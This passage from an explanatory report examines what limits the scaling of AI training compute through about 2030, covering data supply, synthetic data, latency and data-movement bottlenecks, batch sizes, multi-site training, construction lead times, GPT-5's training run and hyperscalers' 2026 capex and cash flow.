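The lower figures overstate the problem, however. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that greater sparsity gave a better model at every compute budget it tested, so a sparse run that stops at 1e28 FLOP can produce a better model than a dense run with the same compute. A developer with spare compute and too little text could also make the model less sparse.

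### Paying for data with compute

Epoch's estimate that model-written text would double the compute for a run comes from a short calculation. If a developer trains a new model with ten times the compute of an existing one, the new model will have √10 (about 3.2) times as many parameters.

The old model, with N parameters, needs 2N operations to write a token. To write as well as a model trained with ten times the compute, it has to reason step by step, which Epoch assumed would take ten times as many operations per token, or 20N. Training the new model on that token takes six operations for each of its 3.2N parameters, or about 19N. Writing the data therefore takes about as much compute as training on it. A developer with enough chips and power for 2e29 FLOP could train a model with about 1e29 and use the rest to write its data.

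Paying people to write would be less practical. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. A year's output would be almost as much as all the good text in Epoch's central estimate, and the wages would be close to the price of the computing cluster.

OpenAI's models alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or over 36 trillion a year, but it is less clear whether such text is good enough to train on. When developers train each new model on the output of the last, errors can accumulate and the text can become more and more uniform, a problem known as model collapse. Training on model-written text works best where software can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) argues that nobody can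 check most other kinds of text reliably, and that model-written text lacks the variety of human language. Epoch was more hopeful, because judging a text is often easier than writing it and models can do some of the judging. But it knew of no frontier model trained mainly on synthetic data, and left such data out of its range.

Epoch's factor of two could also be too low. The calculation assumes that ten times as much reasoning produces text worth ten times the training compute. Epoch noted that such gains usually stop after a factor of 10 to 100, and sooner if the checking is unreliable. AlphaGo Zero is a precedent for using far more compute to generate data than to train on it. Epoch estimates that DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute to play the games as to train the model on them.

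Reinforcement learning is another way to use compute without more text. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. In spring 2025, *Slowdown After 2028* doubted that this taught models much that was new. It cited tests in which a trained model solved more problems than the original when each had only a few attempts, but fewer when each had many (between 8 and 400, depending on the type of problem). The training had apparently made the model better at using abilities it already had. The tests covered at most 450 training steps, so they are weak evidence about reinforcement learning on the scale of a frontier run, and the essay expected the question to stay open until about 2028.

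### Why more chips cannot shorten a run indefinitely

Even with unlimited data, a run has to finish. Its updates happen in sequence, and so do the layers within each update, so the delays add up however many chips share the work:

shortest run = (tokens ÷ batch size) × layers × delay per layer

Epoch estimated the delay for a server of eight closely linked GPUs. Even a tiny matrix multiplication, the basic operation in training, takes a GPU about 4.5 microseconds, and combining the result with those of the other GPUs in the server takes another 9.2. Each layer needs four multiplications in sequence on the forward pass and four on the backward pass. The delay per layer is therefore eight times 13.7 microseconds, or about 110, which Epoch rounded up to 120.

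In Epoch's example, a model with 700 trillion parameters trains on 20 tokens for each of them, or 1.4e16 tokens, in batches of 60 million. That takes 233 million updates. With about 850 layers at 120 microseconds each, an update lasts at least a tenth of a second:

233 million × 850 × 120 microseconds ≈ 24 million seconds, or nine months

The run would use 6e31 FLOP, and adding chips would not allow a larger one in the same time. Epoch assumed that the number of layers grows in proportion to roughly the cube root of the model's size. If the number of layers equaled the cube root, this model would have 89,000 layers and the run would take almost 80 years.

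Today's runs are far below this limit. By the same rule, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would have about 120 layers and need at least 14 milliseconds per update, whereas Meta's updates took about five seconds.

A cluster big enough for 6e31 FLOP would also have to split each layer across many servers, and signals take longer between servers than within one. With 16 servers working on each multiplication, Epoch calculated a delay of 400 microseconds per layer, which lowers the limit to 7e30 FLOP. Epoch's range of 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP covers both cases and allows for batches that grow with the model.

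### When chips start waiting for data

As training runs grow, delays make them inefficient well before making them impossible. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, simulated three-month runs of increasing size and searched for the best way to divide each one among its chips. For H100s in servers of eight, utilisation began to fall substantially at about 2e28 FLOP, and runs became impossible beyond about 2e31 FLOP.

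Utilisation falls because larger clusters have to split the work into smaller pieces. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations but only 3d² reads and writes, so halving d divides the arithmetic by eight but the data movement by only four. Below about 900 rows, an H100 at 8-bit precision takes longer to move data to and from memory than to do the arithmetic. Transfers between chips cause similar delays. A faster chip can make the problem worse. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* notes that the H100 becomes inefficient at a smaller run size than the older A100, because its links and memory have not sped up as much as its arithmetic.

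A developer can still exceed 2e28 FLOP by accepting lower utilisation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected utilisation to fall with about the third or fourth root of the number of chips. Ten times as many chips would then deliver about five times the compute, so each FLOP would cost twice as much. Slow data movement therefore reduces the size of run a developer can afford, but it sets a technical limit only near 2e31 FLOP, where extra chips add no compute. A developer would probably run out of money before reaching that limit, since even a run of 1e30 FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

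### How large a batch can be

Both thresholds depend heavily on the critical batch size, because larger batches mean fewer updates and more work for each chip between exchanges. In a formula that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018, the benefit of a larger batch levels off:

improvement per update = greatest possible improvement ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, an update achieves half of the greatest possible improvement. A batch ten times as large raises that to 91%, so each update uses ten times the computation for less than twice the progress.

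The critical batch size grows as a model improves, because the remaining errors are subtler and it takes more examples to see how to correct them. From this, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph inferred that the critical batch size rises with about the cube root of the model's size. The number of layers rises almost as fast, so the two effects nearly cancel out. But there is little evidence on how batch size grows. The developer DeepSeek reported faster growth, which would mean that utilisation falls at 3e33 FLOP rather than 2e28. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered that rather optimistic.

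Another rule for the critical batch size, 17.75 × tokens^0.47, appeared within days of their paper. When Epoch used it in the simulation, utilisation held up until about 3e30 FLOP. For the 15.6 trillion tokens of Llama 3.1 405B, the rule gives a critical batch size of 28 million tokens. Meta's largest batches had 16 million, so the rule looks reasonable at that scale. For the 700-trillion-parameter example, a scale at which nobody had tested the rule, it gives nearly 700 million tokens, more than ten times what Epoch assumed.

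### Larger groups of linked chips

The figure of 2e28 also assumes fast links only within servers of eight chips. Newer systems link more chips together, and according to *Slowdown After 2028*, the Stargate site in Abilene uses racks of 72 Blackwell chips, Nvidia's successor to the H100.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph did not simulate these racks, but two of their other cases show the effect of better links. When they let any number of H100s communicate at the speed used inside a server, utilisation held up until 4e29 FLOP, a twentyfold improvement. They also calculated a limit for H100 servers joined in a SuperPOD, an Nvidia system with 4.5 times the usual bandwidth between servers. In their simplified formula, the efficient run size rises with the fourth power of that bandwidth, so delay replaced bandwidth as the main limit, at about 3e30 FLOP.

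A rack of 72 should therefore move the threshold above 2e28 FLOP, but probably not as far as 4e29. Each rack must still communicate with thousands of others over slower links, and a Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so it needs more data per second to stay busy. Reducing delays is harder. According to Epoch, delay has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought a tenfold cut was perhaps the most current technology could achieve. Together with fast links everywhere, such a cut would move the threshold to 5e31 FLOP.

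### Training across distant sites

Sites that share a training run can each process part of every batch. Combining their results around Epoch's 11,000-kilometre loop of American data centre regions adds 110 milliseconds to each update, which leaves time for 240 million updates in 300 days. At 60 million tokens per update, the loop could support a run of about 6e31 FLOP, so distance alone is not a serious obstacle.

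Bandwidth is a tighter limit, because every site has to send and receive corrections for all of the model's parameters. Epoch started with a single switch from 2024 that handles 51.2 terabits (trillion bits) per second. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, at eight bits each, the exchange takes:

2 × 16 trillion × 8 bits ÷ 51.2 trillion bits per second = 5 seconds

The factor of two arises because the sites first add up their corrections and then distribute the total. At five seconds per update, 300 days allow about 5 million updates and 310 trillion tokens, which is the right amount of data for a model of that size. The run would use 3e28 FLOP. A larger model would need more tokens, and each exchange would take longer.

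With the batch size and duration fixed, the largest possible run is proportional to the bandwidth. A run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 340 terabits per second between neighbouring sites, the capacity of seven such switches. Google has used 32 switches at each site in its own long-distance network, enough for 16 in each direction around a loop. The 340-terabit estimate assumes that the chips keep calculating while the sites exchange results. If they had to wait, or if the run had to finish in 100 days, the links would need to be several times as fast. Epoch expected links of 4,000 to 20,000 terabits per second by 2030, enough for runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP.

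The cables would cost little compared with the chips. MAREA, a 6,000-kilometre cable under the Atlantic, carries 200 terabits per second and cost $165 million. At that price, providing 340 terabits per second around the whole loop would cost about $500 million, though cables on land may cost more or less.

Google had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres by the time of Epoch's analysis. It did not say how many or how far apart they were, and sites in the same region would have had much shorter delays than the loop. If the two or three sites needed for a 6 GW run were 1,000 kilometres apart, a signal would take five milliseconds to travel between them, which is negligible in an update that lasts several seconds. The developer would mainly need enough fibre between the sites.

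## 2025: longer building times and smaller training runs

The estimates for 2030 assumed that somebody would order the power stations, chips and fibre early enough. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that investors probably wouldn't, because they could not know what a much larger cluster would earn. It expected growth in developers' computing capacity to slow soon. In what looked like an early sign of a slowdown, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February.

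### Investing one step at a time

The second phase of Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A cluster a thousand times as large would cost at least $10 trillion, and an investor who overestimated its value could lose most of that. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. A tenfold expansion would cost $100 billion, and the investor could see what the resulting models earn before deciding whether to pay for another expansion. Smaller steps also let researchers check that a training method works at ten times the scale before they rely on it at a thousand times.

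The investor's wait at each step depends on the lead time, which Epoch measured from planning a project to deploying the model. Larger steps take longer because they require construction further back in the supply chain.

| Investment in compute | What has to happen | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About 0 years |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 0.5 years |
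| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power station | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Re-equip an existing chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Cloud companies rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips at a few days' notice, enough for a run of about 1e24 FLOP. Meta needed six months to add 10,000 chips to a research cluster. At the largest scale in the table, a new factory takes about three years to build, and Epoch added one or two years for permits and preparation. The lead time grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute.

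### How a one-year delay becomes five

OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, and this stock was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch calculated that longer lead times would move the date to around 2035.

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes only 1.8 tenfold increases, so an extra year for each would seem to add less than two years. Epoch's delay is longer because the waits accumulate. A simple version of the calculation reproduces its date. Suppose that growth which used to take one year now takes 1 + x years, where x is the number of tenfold increases since 2025. At 2.2 times a year, a tenfold increase used to take 2.9 years, so the total time is:

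time = 2.9 years × (x + x²/2)

For x = 1.8, the first term gives the original 5.3 years, and the second adds nearly five more.

The result depends on the assumed delay. Epoch assumed a delay of one year per tenfold increase in most of its argument but eight months near the end, and it considered four months plausible. An eight-month delay gives early 2034, and a four-month delay gives 2032. The date also depends on investors waiting for results. If they ordered each cluster on the old schedule and it arrived later, the delay would not accumulate, and the trillion-dollar cluster would be ready in 2032 even with a delay of a full year per tenfold increase.

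The forecast covers a company's whole stock of compute. Epoch thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because developers could use a larger share of that stock for each run.

### A model that would spend $25 trillion at once

In March 2025 the same institute, Epoch AI, had published a model that gave a very different answer. *GATE* (2025) simulates how AI investment and economic growth affect each other. With its default settings, the model puts about a fifth of world output into AI immediately. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, give the optimal investment for 2025 as $25 trillion, 50 times the budget of the Stargate programme.

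In the simulation, investment in chips, factories and research increases effective compute. More compute for training and running models lets AI do more of the tasks that people are paid for. Output rises, and the economy reinvests part of it in AI. A single planner chooses how much to invest at each date to maximise the value of the world's consumption over time. Potlogea and Ho put the total pay of the world's workers at about $50 trillion a year. If full automation were worth that much each year, an investment of $25 trillion would pay for itself if it brought automation forward by six months.

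Three assumptions separate this planner from Epoch's cautious investors. The planner knows in advance how much compute each degree of automation will take. It counts benefits to everyone, whereas an investor counts only the returns it can collect. *GATE* also makes rapid expansion more expensive but doesn't explicitly model a sequence of sites and factories that each take years to build.

Potlogea and Ho tested changes to the first two. Letting developers capture less of the value of their research barely altered the initial investment. They then also had the planner assume a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks. Together the changes cut initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still some $16 trillion a year. Uncertainty about automation therefore explains only part of the gap between the simulation and reality. They could not identify the main cause,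 but their other candidates included future regulation, taxes and the cost of robots for physical work.

The missing building times seem to explain much of this. At $30,000 each, all the H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered by late 2025 would have cost about $450 billion. Anyone who tried to spend $25 trillion that year would mostly have driven up prices. Epoch advised against treating the simulation's results as precise predictions. They are more useful as a reason to think that the economic limit could rise a long way if investors became convinced that AI would automate most work.

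### Can builders and investors avoid the wait?

Even xAI's Colossus, an exceptionally fast project, took about nine months from the start of construction to a released model. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company was told that the cluster would take 24 months, but built it in 122 days and doubled it in another 92. Epoch AI replied that one to two years was more typical. It dates the first 100,000 chips to the start of September 2024, so construction must have begun around May. Grok 3, the model that xAI built Colossus to train, came out in February 2025.

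Other steps can overlap. A company can apply for permits before it has the funding, and open a large site one building at a time. Investors may also be able to judge the next investment before the new cluster's models are ready. Epoch suggested that better tests of economic usefulness could give them an earlier signal, and revenue from existing models has since given them one. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the next quarter.

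Revenue is still an imperfect guide to whether a larger run will be worth its cost. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's gross profit over its four months as OpenAI's main model did not cover the research and development costs of the four months before its launch. Epoch added that an unprofitable model can still be a good investment, because it attracts customers and much of the research also applies to its successor.

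### Building times in 2026

The data centres that opened in 2026 allow a first test of the table. In late 2025 Epoch AI expected five American sites to reach a gigawatt of total power between January and July. The comparison below uses Epoch AI's capacity figures for November 2026 and adds 20 to 40% for cooling and other overheads.

| Site | Expected to reach 1 GW | Total power in November 2026 |
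|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | About 1.2 GW |
| Colossus 2 | February | About 1.3 GW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March | 0.8 to 0.9 GW |
| Prometheus | May | 0.8 to 0.9 GW |
| Abilene | July | 1.0 to 1.2 GW |

Most of these sites were late by months rather than years. New Carlisle probably passed a gigawatt in March. xAI had planned to bring Colossus 2 to that size in 12 months, but in April the site had only about half of the necessary computing capacity, and in June Epoch expected the next large addition in July. Reaching a gigawatt there therefore took at least 14 months, and more likely 16 or longer.

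Epoch AI now estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes 2.1 years to build, based on the sites it tracks. The 2025 table gives 2 to 3 years, but the two figures cover different periods. The newer one runs from when Epoch AI first sees land clearing or construction until the site reaches a gigawatt, so it excludes planning and permits beforehand and model training afterwards. With those included, the total for a site of this size seems likely to be about three years, so the 2025 estimate was roughly right or slightly short.

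Some projects have sped up. The 2025 article cited Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana as an example of a slow build, due in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch now expects the site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. But Epoch's June 2026 projection showed no computing capacity there at the end of 2026, so nearly all of it would have to open in a single year.

Data center construction has become faster, while waits for utility power have grown longer. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), a report by the satellite-monitoring company SynMax, found that construction had become five months faster across 138 projects that had broken ground. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor, citing the property firm JLL, reports an average wait of four years between asking a utility for power and receiving it, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. Projects that can't get power often never break ground,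 so SynMax's sample excludes them. A gigawatt site that opens after two years of construction may have joined the queue for power much earlier, or may have its own generators.

The predicted slowdown has not yet appeared at company level. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, around triple its 2025 spending. The lead-time formula implies that the first tripling from $15 billion should take 1.7 years instead of 1.4, and OpenAI did it in less time than either. These early data are a weak test of the forecast, though, because most of the predicted delay comes after 2028.

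The planned power of the largest single sites falls short of the recent trend, and their computing capacity is also due to grow more slowly. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but it would double only about every ten months if it grew from Colossus 2's present 1.5 million H100-equivalents to Hyperion's 3.7 million in January 2028.

### Why GPT-5 was probably a smaller run

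Building times affected training runs before they affected total capacity. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, so GPT-5 would have needed on the order of 1e27 FLOP to continue the pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI chose a smaller run because it had found a cheaper way to improve its models and lacked the time and chips to apply it at full size.

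In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. Post-training then adapts it to useful work, partly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. In Epoch's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, so tripling pre-training would cost another $400 million, and tripling post-training another $4 million. Around September 2024, researchers developed methods that made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pre-training, so developers could get the same improvement for about 1% of the price.

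Epoch estimated that with these methods a developer could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. A $22 million model could then replace the $202 million one. Epoch based the factor of ten on limited data, and the saving varies between benchmarks. The saving also applies only to the final run, since the new methods needed more experiments. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 may well have taken more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

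OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But experiments on larger models take more time and compute, and reinforcement learning needs good problems, which people have to design. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something soon, since Anthropic's models were better at programming than its own.

Chip supply ruled out the largest option. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months. He thought this would have been "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI needed the chips for experiments and for its users. Epoch later estimated that OpenAI had only 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, so a run using 250,000 would have occupied nearly two thirds of them.

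Counting only FLOP somewhat exaggerates how much smaller GPT-5's training run was. During reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time generating answers, which uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5 to 20% for this work on the Chinese models they studied, compared with 15 to 35% for pre-training. At those rates, the same number of FLOP takes about twice as much chip time as in pre-training.

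### What another tenfold increase buys

Many observers took the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 as evidence that more pre-training had stopped helping. The blogger tmychow tested this in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* by extrapolating from Meta's Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months of each other, so algorithms had little time to improve. At ten times GPT-4's compute, the extrapolation predicted benchmark results about as good as GPT-4.5's, or slightly worse. GPT-4.5 was apparently as good as its size implied, but other ways of improving a model had become much cheaper.

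A scaling law shows how a run can work as expected and still be poor value. Researchers measure a model's errors in predicting text by its loss, which falls as a small power of compute:

loss = floor + k × compute^(−a)

The floor is the part of text that no model can predict, k is a constant, and a is a small positive number. If a is 0.15, a value chosen for illustration, ten times the compute removes 29% of the loss above the floor, and halving that part of the loss takes about 100 times the compute.

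| Cost of the run | Loss above the floor | Reduction per extra $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 100 | |
| $500 million | 71 | 6.5 |
| $5 billion | 50 | 0.5 |

Both steps follow the same law, but a dollar spent on the second yields about a fourteenth as much improvement. OpenAI's projected research budget for 2025 could have covered a $5 billion run, but that would have left only $4 billion for all other research. Experiments that cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by two-thirds would be worth as much as tripling the size of the run, and the savings would apply to later models too. Bigger models also cost more to serve, which may have been another reason to keep GPT-5 small.

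However, customers don't pay for lower loss, and a small reduction in loss may let a model do far more valuable work. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used a measure closer to practical value, the time horizon developed by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate.

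Whitfill and colleagues explain this with a model in which task length depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and experiments improve the algorithms. Since both task length and compute have grown exponentially, task length must be a power of effective compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of task length. They checked the power law within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where algorithms stay fixed while compute varies. A single slope for all the models and benchmarks explained 91% of the variation, but the gains seemed to level off for the largest models.

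If the power law continues to hold, steady growth in compute will keep lengthening the tasks that models can do, even as the loss falls more and more slowly. Whether a tenfold larger run is worth its price then depends on how much more customers will pay for a model that can work several times as long on its own. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's own spending plans, in which compute growth slows around 2028. AI models would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. This estimate depends on the assumption that AI researchers cannot speed up algorithmic progress without more compute. If they can, the delay would be shorter.

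### Training, experiments and users compete for chips

OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch, after giving research the larger share in 2024. If final runs still took about a tenth of research compute, they accounted for roughly 5% of the total. OpenAI had about a million H100-equivalents on average that year. At 40% utilisation, 5% of them could do:

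50,000 × 1e15 × 0.40 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 6e26 FLOP

That is slightly more than the compute of Grok 4, spread over all of OpenAI's final runs for the year. The estimate is rough, because the tenth is a share of spending in 2024 and reinforcement learning gets fewer FLOP from each chip. Even so, a developer could make a run much larger by moving chips from other work. Giving 20% of the total to one run would make it at least four times as large.

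Developers give up more by moving chips to a training run when the chips' other uses are valuable, and those uses are growing. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that a leading developer would eventually give about 35% of its compute to experiments, 20% to generating training data, and around 20% each to training runs and outside customers. Most of the remainder would run AI systems that do research. That last use is already growing quickly. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

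### Did runs start growing again in 2026?

Epoch expected the shift to smaller runs to be temporary, because post-training compute could not stay small for long. By one estimate, developers could increase it tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months. After that, tripling post-training compute would mean doubling the compute for the whole run, and further pre-training would become competitive again. Epoch therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It was less sure how long the growth would then last, since good text or problems for reinforcement learning might run short.

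Public data do not yet show a recovery. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached 2.5e27 FLOP by then. But developers are secretive about their newest models, so the lack of a larger known run is weak evidence of a pause. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, leads Epoch's index of model capabilities, which could be the result of a larger training run, but also of better algorithms or more post-training.

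The chips for a larger run are now easier to spare. The 250,000 H100-equivalents that would have taken up nearly two thirds of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024 were about 14% a year later. Colossus 2 could do 1e27 FLOP in around ten days at 8-bit precision. You did not expect a pre-training run of that size until 2027. If none has happened by then, a shortage of chips will no longer be enough to explain why.

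## 2026: cash, debt and shortages during the data centre build-out

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so other companies have to fund each larger cluster. Much of the money comes from Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle, which used to pay for data centres mostly with cash from their existing businesses. In 2026 their spending grew to roughly match that cash. Many American data centre projects also fell behind schedule because they lacked power, equipment or permits.

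### When spending overtook cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it invests. Free cash flow is what remains after subtracting capex, which here means payments for property and equipment. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared capex and operating cash flow at these five companies, using their regulatory filings since the release of GPT-4. Their combined capex had grown about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. If both trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Other reasonable ways of fitting the trends moved the date by about three months.

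The companies have since published results for that quarter.

| Company | Crossing date on Epoch's trends | Free cash flow in the latest results |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already past | −$5.4 billion (June to August) |
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | −$42.4 billion (12 months to September) |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion (July to September) |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion (July to September) |
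| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion (July to September) |

The four companies other than Amazon had a combined surplus of about $2 billion, so the group was in deficit if Amazon's capex exceeded its operating cash flow by more than that. Amazon's yearly figure implies an average deficit of $10.6 billion a quarter (Amazon, 2026), so the group's capex almost certainly overtook its operating cash flow by the predicted date.

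Alphabet's and Meta's capex exceeded their operating cash flow much earlier than their own trends implied. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Alphabet would have had a deficit in the third quarter even without its $5.2 billion payment for a European fine. Meta (2026) also reported a deficit, but this is less certain because Meta's capex includes some lease payments that Epoch leaves out.

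Microsoft's surplus was larger partly because construction was late. It had forecast capex of $50 billion for the quarter but spent $45.2 billion. The company told investors that outside suppliers had delivered some capacity later than expected, as CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reported.

All five companies remain profitable because they spread the cost of chips over several years in their accounts. Profits can keep rising for some time after free cash flow turns negative.

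### Debt, new shares or slower growth

If both trends continued for a year after the crossing, capex would be about 1.4 times operating cash flow (1.70 ÷ 1.23). The five companies plan to spend about $800 billion on capex in 2026. Starting from that level, a year after the crossing they would be spending nearly $1.4 trillion a year and would need about $380 billion of it from sources other than operating cash flow. After two years the gap would exceed $1 trillion. Epoch did not allow for the extra cash that new data centres will bring in, so these figures apply only if the investment does not speed up cash growth.

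Alphabet has started to raise money well before it needs to. In the third quarter it borrowed $28.7 billion by selling bonds and sold $12.4 billion of new shares, although it still held $265 billion in cash and securities, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Those reserves would cover seven years of cash deficits at the third quarter's rate of $9.1 billion, but the deficits are likely to grow. Rijo calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026) that Alphabet must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year. If operating cash flow stayed at $42 billion, the quarterly deficit would be $21 billion to $31 billion. Alphabet also plans to increase capex significantly in 2027.

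Oracle has less room to borrow because it has $125 billion of debt and S&P Global downgraded its credit rating in July. It sold $20 billion of new shares in a single quarter (Oracle, 2026) and has persuaded customers to pay in advance or bring their own chips. Customer prepayments covered about $11.4 billion of its $28.5 billion of capex from June to August, according to CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears*. An AI developer that pays in advance has to raise part of the up-front cost itself, so it gains less from renting.

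In October, Oracle said its capex would peak in this fiscal year and the next, and pledged to raise no more than another $20 billion for AI through fiscal 2030. Of the five companies, Oracle has come closest to choosing slower growth.

Leases add to these commitments without appearing in the capex figures. At the end of February, Oracle had signed $261 billion of leases that had not yet started, nearly all for data centres, with terms of 15 to 19 years, according to Primary Ignition's *Oracle Cloud Revenue Growth Hits 30% as $664B Backlog Mounts* (2026). Spread evenly over 17 years, they would cost about $15 billion a year, a sixth of the revenue Oracle expects this fiscal year.

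Whether companies take on more debt or slow their spending growth affects how quickly the supply of computing power can grow. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips deliver about 30% more computing per dollar each year. With capex growing 70% a year, the computing power that companies can buy multiplies by about 2.2 each year. If capex grew only as fast as operating cash flow, that factor would fall to about 1.6.

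These constraints matter for the up-front cost of future clusters, but they do not yet limit the amortised cost of a single run. Even a billion-dollar run would cost little more than 0.1% of the five companies' combined capex for 2026.

### Frontier developers' share of the world's chips

Slower growth in total supply would not immediately slow the leading developers, because they use a minority of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably had more than 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million in total, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running, depending on how long installation takes. Together, the three developers therefore had 20 to 30% of those running.

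Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power, but they also use it to serve cloud customers and to choose which posts, videos and advertisements to show people. Epoch guesses that their frontier AI divisions use about half of that third. If so, the five best-equipped developers have less than half of the world's total. The rest runs smaller companies' models, freely available models, and systems for images, video and biology, among other things.

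OpenAI's share of the total has grown. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's roughly quadrupled. Epoch used these rates to illustrate how long the leading companies could continue to outgrow the rest. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total and keep growing a third faster than the world does, then:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

Their share would reach 40% in about two and a half years and more than 80% in five. If all five leading developers grew this fast from a combined share of 45%, they would reach 80% in two years. Once they have most of the chips, they can't grow much faster than total supply.

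Epoch calculated that quadrupling computing power every year would then require capex to more than double annually, even with cheaper chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, capex would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of current US GDP. Epoch thought this possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Stijn van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, projects that American spending on AI infrastructure will total more than $10 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That averages about $1.3 trillion a year, far too little to keep quadrupling computing power annually.

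Training runs have even more room to grow than the developers do. OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's computing power, but only about a twentieth of that, well under 1% of the world total, went to final runs. Even if total chip supply stopped growing for a year, a developer could do a much larger run by moving chips from other work.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and spend

The two companies are paying for their growth with revenue and investors' money. Neither publishes full accounts, so outsiders know some of the figures only from press reports or internal documents. The table gives the figures from Epoch AI's May article.

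| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute spending, 2025 | $16 billion | Press reports |
| OpenAI's compute spending, 2026 | $50 billion | Testimony by its president, Greg Brockman |
| OpenAI's power capacity, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | Company statement |
| OpenAI's power capacity, 2027 | "Low double-digit" GW | Internal forecast |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue, May 2026 | Nearly $45 billion | Press reports |
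| Anthropic's compute spending, second quarter of 2026 | $6 billion, twice the first quarter's | Press reports |
| Anthropic's power capacity, end of 2025 | 1.4 GW | Estimate in an internal OpenAI memo |

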